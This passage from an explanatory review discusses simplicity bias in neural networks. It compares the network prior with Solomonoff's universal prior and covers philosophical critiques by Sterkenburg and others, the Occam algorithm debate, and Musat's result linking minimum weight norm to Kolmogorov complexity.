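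Because of the factor (1 − ε)^m, the preferred complexity also depends on the amount of data. If P(f) falls as 2^(-K), a rule that is 10 bits simpler than the true one but wrong on 10% of inputs remains the likelier choice until there are about 66 examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar trade-off by treating learning as data compression. Its ideal learner minimises the bits needed to describe a model plus the bits needed to describe the labels given that model. The learner uses a simple shortcut when data are scarce and moves on to more complex features once their accuracy saves more bits on the labels than the longer model description adds. Networks trained on digits with added colours and watermarks changed features in the same order as the ideal learner. Marty and colleagues estimate complexity with prequential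 coding, so their results do not directly test the Lempel-Ziv bound.

### What counts as simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that P(f) correlates with other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. When Mingard and colleagues replaced Lempel-Ziv complexity with two other measures, P(K) still differed in much the same way between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8.

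Some functions fit the pattern less well. The parity function, which is 1 when an even number of inputs are 1, has a very short rule. Its bit string is the Thue-Morse sequence with zeros and ones swapped, so the Lempel-Ziv estimator has trouble detecting the rule. Networks with five inputs, trained on 16 examples, did worse than chance on it. Another function, which is 1 when the last two inputs are equal, has the bit string 1001 repeated eight times. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity is low, yet it never appeared in 10^8 random networks, and trained networks did not generalise well on it. With seven inputs and 100 examples, networks learned both functions. Flipping one input always changes the output of parity, and often changes the output of the other function. One possible explanation is that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs rarely change between similar inputs, which is a different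 property from having a short description.

The tests on images use the critical sample ratio, a measure closer to this kind of smoothness. It is the fraction of images for which some small change to the pixels would change the network's answer. In 20,000 random networks applied to 1,000 MNIST images, a wider spread of initial weights shifted P(K) towards higher ratios. After training, errors on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose with σ_w and with the number of layers. These results agree with those for seven inputs. But the critical sample ratio is not a description length, so there is no reason to expect 2^K functions at each value, and these tests cannot show the cancellation. The authors say they know of no study comparing complexity measures on these image collections.

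### The referees' objections

One referee opposed publication to the end, largely because the seven-input setting was "extremely unrealistic". The authors compared it to the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down and still reproduces the essential behavior of magnetism. They pointed out that their network can compute all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, so the full puzzle still arises. They also ran an experiment with 128 inputs, in which networks with small σ_w learned a simple target and no network learned a random one. This answers part of the objection, but the larger experiment does not test the slope, because nobody can measure P(f) across 2^(2^128) functions.

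A different referee doubted that the puzzle was still open. Infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, an older family of learning techniques, and theorists can already calculate how well those methods generalise. The error is low when a few of the patterns the kernel favours can describe the target. The authors replied that this theory gives the error for a particular task but does not explain why networks and real tasks match so often. The referee accepted this and recommended publication. The reply is fair, but it depends on real tasks being simple, which the experiments on random weights cannot establish.

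*Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, a University of Oxford commentary for the public, says the result helps explain the networks that "power modern AI". The paper is more cautious, and attributes much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 to biases that training adds to the original simplicity bias.

### Depth can remove the bias or create it

A simple architecture does not guarantee simplicity bias. In the supplement to the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues consider tanh networks with infinitely many, infinitely wide layers, and let σ_w grow to infinity. The outputs for any two different inputs then become uncorrelated. Each answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so every function on m inputs has probability 2^(-m). Yet this network can be described as briefly as a biased one. Nobody has yet calculated how quickly the bias disappears as networks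 approach this limit.

Mozeika, Li and Saad, in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020), also found that the effect of depth depends on the units. Infinitely deep random machines made of majority gates, which output the more common value among their inputs, can produce all Boolean functions with equal probability. Greater depth can restrict the range of functions when the units are ReLUs or AND and OR gates, and infinitely deep ReLU networks compute only constant functions.

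In Fink's layered machine, depth creates the bias. The machine has k inputs, layers of k nodes, and a single output node at the top. Each node computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of the k nodes directly below it. With only the output node, all functions are equally likely. With two inputs and one layer between them and the output, there are 16^3 = 4,096 ways to choose the node functions, and the whole machine can compute 16 different functions. The constant function "true" comes from 680 of these choices (about 17%), while "copy the first input" comes from only 168 (about 4%).

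Let N = 2^k be the number of input patterns, and suppose the machine outputs 1 for i of them. A new layer at the bottom maps each input pattern to a random one of the N patterns, so each then gives the output 1 with probability i/N. The new number of 1s is distributed like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability i/N. Once this number reaches 0 or N, the machine computes a constant, and adding more layers doesn't change it.

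The constant functions begin to dominate at a depth of around 2^k layers, or 128 for seven inputs. Before then, repeated layers spread the probability of the non-constant functions almost evenly over the possible numbers of 1s. Only N functions have a single 1, so each is far more likely than any one of the many functions with 1s in half the positions. Fink measures the information in a function by the bits needed to state how many 1s it has and then to pick it out from all functions with that number. As depth increases, a plot of the non-constant functions' log probability against this measure approaches a straight line with slope −1. This is the same cancellation as in a flat P(K).

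Width probably explains why depth has opposite effects in Fink's machine and in the chaotic networks. Fink's layers have only k nodes, so two input patterns can lead to the same intermediate pattern, and every later layer then produces the same output for both. In an infinitely wide chaotic network, different inputs remain distinct.

The probability of a function in Fink's model depends only on how many 1s it has, so a summary of the work goes too far in describing depth as driving the machine's outputs towards algorithmic probability. "Copy the first input" has 1s in half the positions, and it is no more likely than an irregular function with the same number of 1s, even though its description is much shorter. Louis's group found in 2019 that random neural networks produce the regular string 0101… much more often than the average function with equally many 0s and 1s, and Fink's model does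 not explain that part of the bias.

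## How close the network prior comes to Solomonoff's universal prior, 2025–2026

If P(f) falls roughly as 2^(-K), the network prior resembles algorithmic probability, the prior used in Solomonoff induction. In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Mingard, Louis and colleagues claim only "an interesting qualitative similarity between Solomonoff induction and learning with simplicity-biased DNNs" (deep neural networks). In both cases, they write, "all hypotheses are included in principle (Epicurus)" while "simpler hypotheses are exponentially preferred (Occam)". Epicurus here refers to the principle of keeping every theory that fits the observations. They add that networks cannot reproduce the universal prior, because networks are computable and the prior is not. In the main text, they leave the formal arguments about Solomonoff's optimality as an "interesting direction to explore".

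### Where the two priors differ

| | Solomonoff's prior | Network prior |
|---|---|---|
| Random input | programs for a universal machine | weights in a fixed architecture |
| Hypotheses | everything a program can produce | functions the architecture can compute |
| Link to complexity | proved upper and lower bounds | upper bound only |
| Measure of complexity | Kolmogorov complexity | Lempel-Ziv or another computable estimate |
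| Guarantee | dominates every computable distribution | nothing comparable |

The last row matters most for prediction. If a predictor uses the network prior and Bayes' rule to forecast the 128 answers of a seven-input function f, one at a time, its total log loss is −log2 P(f). With a uniform prior, the loss would be 128 bits on every function, the same as guessing. If the formula 1/(89r) holds for all 2^128 functions, the loss with the network prior is about 6.5 bits on its most common function and about 134.5 bits on its rarest. With Solomonoff's prior, the loss is at most K(f) bits plus a constant, which limits the loss on any function with a short program. The network prior has no such limit, so a function with a short program can still be among its least probable.

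The five-input networks did worse than chance on parity, for example. A preference for smooth functions could cause this, because flipping any one bit of an input reverses its parity. With 16 of the 32 inputs in the training set, about 98% of the remaining inputs differ by one bit from at least one training input. A learner that copied the answer from the nearest training example would get almost all of them wrong.

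Solomonoff's predictor, given the answers in order, would have a bounded total loss on parity for any number of inputs. The bound includes an unknown constant that could easily exceed 32 bits, so the predictor might do no better on a test this small. Networks also learned the seven-input version of parity, but nothing guarantees that a short rule will be enough for them.

Every learner predicts some functions badly. If 16 of a function's 32 answers are known, there are 65,536 ways to fill in the rest, and any prediction is right in exactly half of them. Every learner's error on those 16 unknown answers therefore averages 50% over all possible targets. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others on average over every possible task.

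Mingard and colleagues point out that learning simple functions well need only slightly raise the average error on the others, because most functions are complex. With seven inputs, fewer than one function in 2^64 has a description more than 64 bits shorter than its full table of answers. Learning all of these perfectly would raise the average error on the rest by less than 3 × 10^(-20). But the theorems don't determine which functions have the higher error. In a test with four inputs, some functions came up in the random networks far less often than the about 1,500 times in 10^8 samples expected if all 65,536 functions were equally likely. A function with a short rule, such as parity, can also be at a disadvantage.

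### Does a match with compression justify the bias?

Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, doubts that Solomonoff's theory can help explain why networks generalise. In March 2026 he used the 2025 paper as the closing example in a critical review of Solomonoff induction.

The argument starts from the fact that any computable distribution has a code that gives likelier strings shorter codewords, as in the derivation of the simplicity bias bound. Every computable predictor therefore favours strings that are simple under some code. For example, a predictor that favoured one particular irregular sequence of coin flips would count as simplicity-biased under a code that gave that sequence a short codeword.

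This is correct, but it doesn't make the network result trivial. Louis's group had already used its Lempel-Ziv measure on RNA and other maps, and did not design it to fit neural networks. Other standard measures gave similar results. Sterkenburg accepts that the match is "interesting and possibly significant", but objects to treating it as a match with *the* universal preference for simplicity.

Calling a network an approximation to Solomonoff's method runs into a similar problem. Practical versions of the method limit program length or running time. Sterkenburg argues that for any computable predictor, some choice of universal machine and limit makes it an approximation. For example, a machine could treat every program starting with 0 as a set of random weights and output the network's function, and act as an ordinary universal machine only for programs starting with a million ones. Ignoring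 programs longer than a million bits then gives the network prior, after rescaling.

Solomonoff's guarantee holds even for that contrived machine, so a preference for more natural machines needs a separate argument. Sterkenburg suspects that any such argument would amount to defending a particular bias. Predictions from different universal machines converge when the data come from a computable source. But the philosopher Sven Neth pointed out in 2023 that this is guaranteed only for the full, uncomputable method, not for the computable approximations needed to make actual predictions. These objections count more against the claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction than against Mingard and colleagues, who claim only a similarity.

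Sterkenburg's most important step is to argue that Solomonoff's method is reliable because of dominance, and that simplicity adds nothing to the proof. Suppose the coin that writes the random programs lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A string of ten ones then has a probability of about 35%, and a string of ten zeros has a probability of one in ten billion, so program length no longer determines probability. Yet Sterkenburg proved in 2017 that such a coin leads to the same class of universal priors as a fair one, and dominance still holds.

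Some bias against complexity remains whenever a computable rule gives weights to an infinite list of hypotheses and the weights add up to at most 1. The weight of each hypothesis is then at most 2^(-K), up to a constant factor, by the same kind of argument as Louis's upper bound. This cannot explain why some learners do well, because it also holds for weights that lead to bad predictions for a very long time.

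Sterkenburg concludes that the match with Lempel-Ziv compression identifies one particular bias and "can only be a starting point" for explaining generalisation. This is convincing as an argument about justification, but less complete as an assessment of the experiments, because Sterkenburg describes only the ReLU networks. The tanh networks did much worse on simple targets when their bias was weaker, which is evidence that the bias matters.

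### The appeal to structured data

Louis's group had already conceded much of this. Mingard and colleagues discuss Sterkenburg's earlier work and accept that "a justification of Occam's razor must be predicated on some prior knowledge". That knowledge need not be about simplicity. For example, a learner might know only that a seven-input Boolean function outputs 1 for exactly 32 of the 128 possible input combinations. This reduces the number of candidate functions by a factor of more than 100 million, but many of the remaining functions are irregular.

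Their case for simplicity is that the tasks people care about have structure. They cite a study that put the effective dimension of the MNIST digits at about 15, although each image has 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, the effective dimension is about 35, and each image has 3,072 values. They also note that one can often remove more than 90% of a network's weights without hurting its performance. These findings are suggestive, but effective dimension doesn't measure description length, and simple images can still have complicated labels.

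Louis gave a fuller answer in a debate with the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who argued in 2020 that "Occam algorithms" do not justify a preference for simple hypotheses. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) agree with that conclusion but reject much of Herrmann's reasoning. An Occam algorithm finds, in reasonable time, a hypothesis that fits all m training examples and has a description of at most ℓ^c × m^α bits, where ℓ is the length of the target's description, c is at least 1, and α is less than 1.

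The guarantee comes from counting the possible hypotheses. With ℓ = 10, c = 1, α = 1/2 and 10,000 examples, the algorithm may use up to 1,000 bits, which allows about 2^1,001 hypotheses. A hypothesis that is wrong on 10% of cases has a probability of about 2^(-1,520) of fitting all the examples, so the chance that any hypothesis this inaccurate fits them all is below 2^(-500).

This calculation requires only that there are not too many hypotheses; they need not be simple. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis, Herrmann's paper used this to propose an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches the same number of hypotheses but takes the most complex ones. They reply that there may be no most complex hypothesis, since a function can have infinitely many descriptions. More importantly, the search has to include the target or something close to it. An Occam algorithm always includes the target, because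 its limit is never below ℓ. A learner that searches some other small set needs to know in advance that the set contains a good answer.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore defend simplicity on pragmatic grounds. Complexity has a natural minimum, so a learner who knows little about the target can start with the simplest hypotheses and allow more complex ones until one fits. They also cite Board and Pitt's 1990 theorem that, for many classes of functions, an Occam algorithm exists whenever an efficient learner does. They don't take this to mean that the Occam algorithm learns better than its rivals.

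This is a good reason to search in order of description length, but it only partly answers Sterkenburg. The number of examples the learner needs still depends on the target's length in the chosen language, and the reply doesn't show that real targets are short. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that learnability itself depends on the choice of language. For them the main question about AI is "why is the data that we care about so simple?" They also warn against "decorative prose", meaning speculative remarks that researchers add to technical papers for effect. Sterkenburg wonders in a footnote whether the remarks about Solomonoff in the 2025 paper are an example.

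Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that researchers have moved from one kind of simplicity to another without a theorem to support the move. Theorems in classical learning theory show that models from a class with limited flexibility have similar errors on training data and new data. Recent explanations, including the one by Mingard and colleagues, rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this second kind of simplicity.

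The closest candidate in Louis's work is the limit on error that depends on P(S), the probability that a random network fits the training set. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that similar bounds are tight only if the prior suits the data. The theorem behind this limit works for any prior, so the limit would be just as low if real tasks were irregular and networks favoured the right irregular functions. A researcher can still estimate P(S) from the training data to check whether the prior suits a given task, without assuming that the world is simple, but the limit cannot explain why P(S) is so often large.

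Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible explanations. They think the idea that the whole world is simple is too strong to be very useful. They are more interested in how people make datasets. CIFAR-10, for instance, consists of 60,000 small images that people sorted into ten classes, and this kind of selection may leave simple patterns for a network to find. They admit that this explanation says less about text gathered from the internet, where people do little to construct the data. A third option is to justify the bias separately for each field.

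### Small weights and short programs

Other researchers have looked for a theorem that connects networks directly to Kolmogorov complexity. The closest result so far concerns the size of a network's weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of computation again and again and add a new memory position at each step. Unlike the networks in Louis's experiments, they can simulate any Turing machine. Their weights must be multiples of a fixed step δ, up to a maximum size. For every computable function f that gives an output for every input, Musat proves that

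min ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f) as K(f) → ∞.

θ is the list of weights, and ‖θ‖_p^p is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p, where p ≥ 1 (for p = 2, the sum of squares). The minimum is over networks of any size that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left-hand side, so a network with a small norm has few of them. A program can describe the network by listing where its k non-zero weights are, using about log2 k bits per weight. The other half turns a program into a network by storing its bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights in a large grid. A small circuit reads the pattern, and the rest of the network runs the program.

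The two sides of the formula may approach each other slowly. For a program of a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000, but Musat's construction needs roughly 375,000 non-zero weights in the grid. A better construction might need fewer.

The result matters for training because engineers often use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Musat shows that the best possible solution under this penalty compresses the data about as well as the single best hypothesis under a prior proportional to 2^(-K(f)). This holds only as tasks become infinitely complex, and only if the penalty's strength suits the task. The result does not establish whether training finds the best solution. Since K(f) is uncomputable, no algorithm can find the minimum norm for every function. The choice of universal machine stops mattering in the limit, but it can still matter for any particular task, so Sterkenburg's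 objection remains.

A small minimum norm is also different from a high probability under random initialisation. The minimum norm depends only on the smallest-norm network that computes f, whereas P(f) is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute f. Levin's coding theorem connects the corresponding quantities for programs, the length of the shortest program and the total probability, but nobody has proved an equivalent for weights. In Louis's tanh networks with σ_w = 1, the squares of the 1,600 weights between two hidden layers add up to about 40, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Nearly all random networks therefore have almost the same norm, whether they compute simple or complex functions.

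Putting a prior directly on the minimum norm doesn't work either. If the probability of a function fell exponentially with its minimum norm, it would fall only as c^(−K/log2 K), where K is the function's complexity and c is some constant. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so their total probability would grow without limit.

Musat also studied ever larger looped transformers with weights drawn independently at random. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produces an output. If that number grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. Musat calls these results partial because nobody yet knows whether the second case can still lead to a sensible prior over programs.
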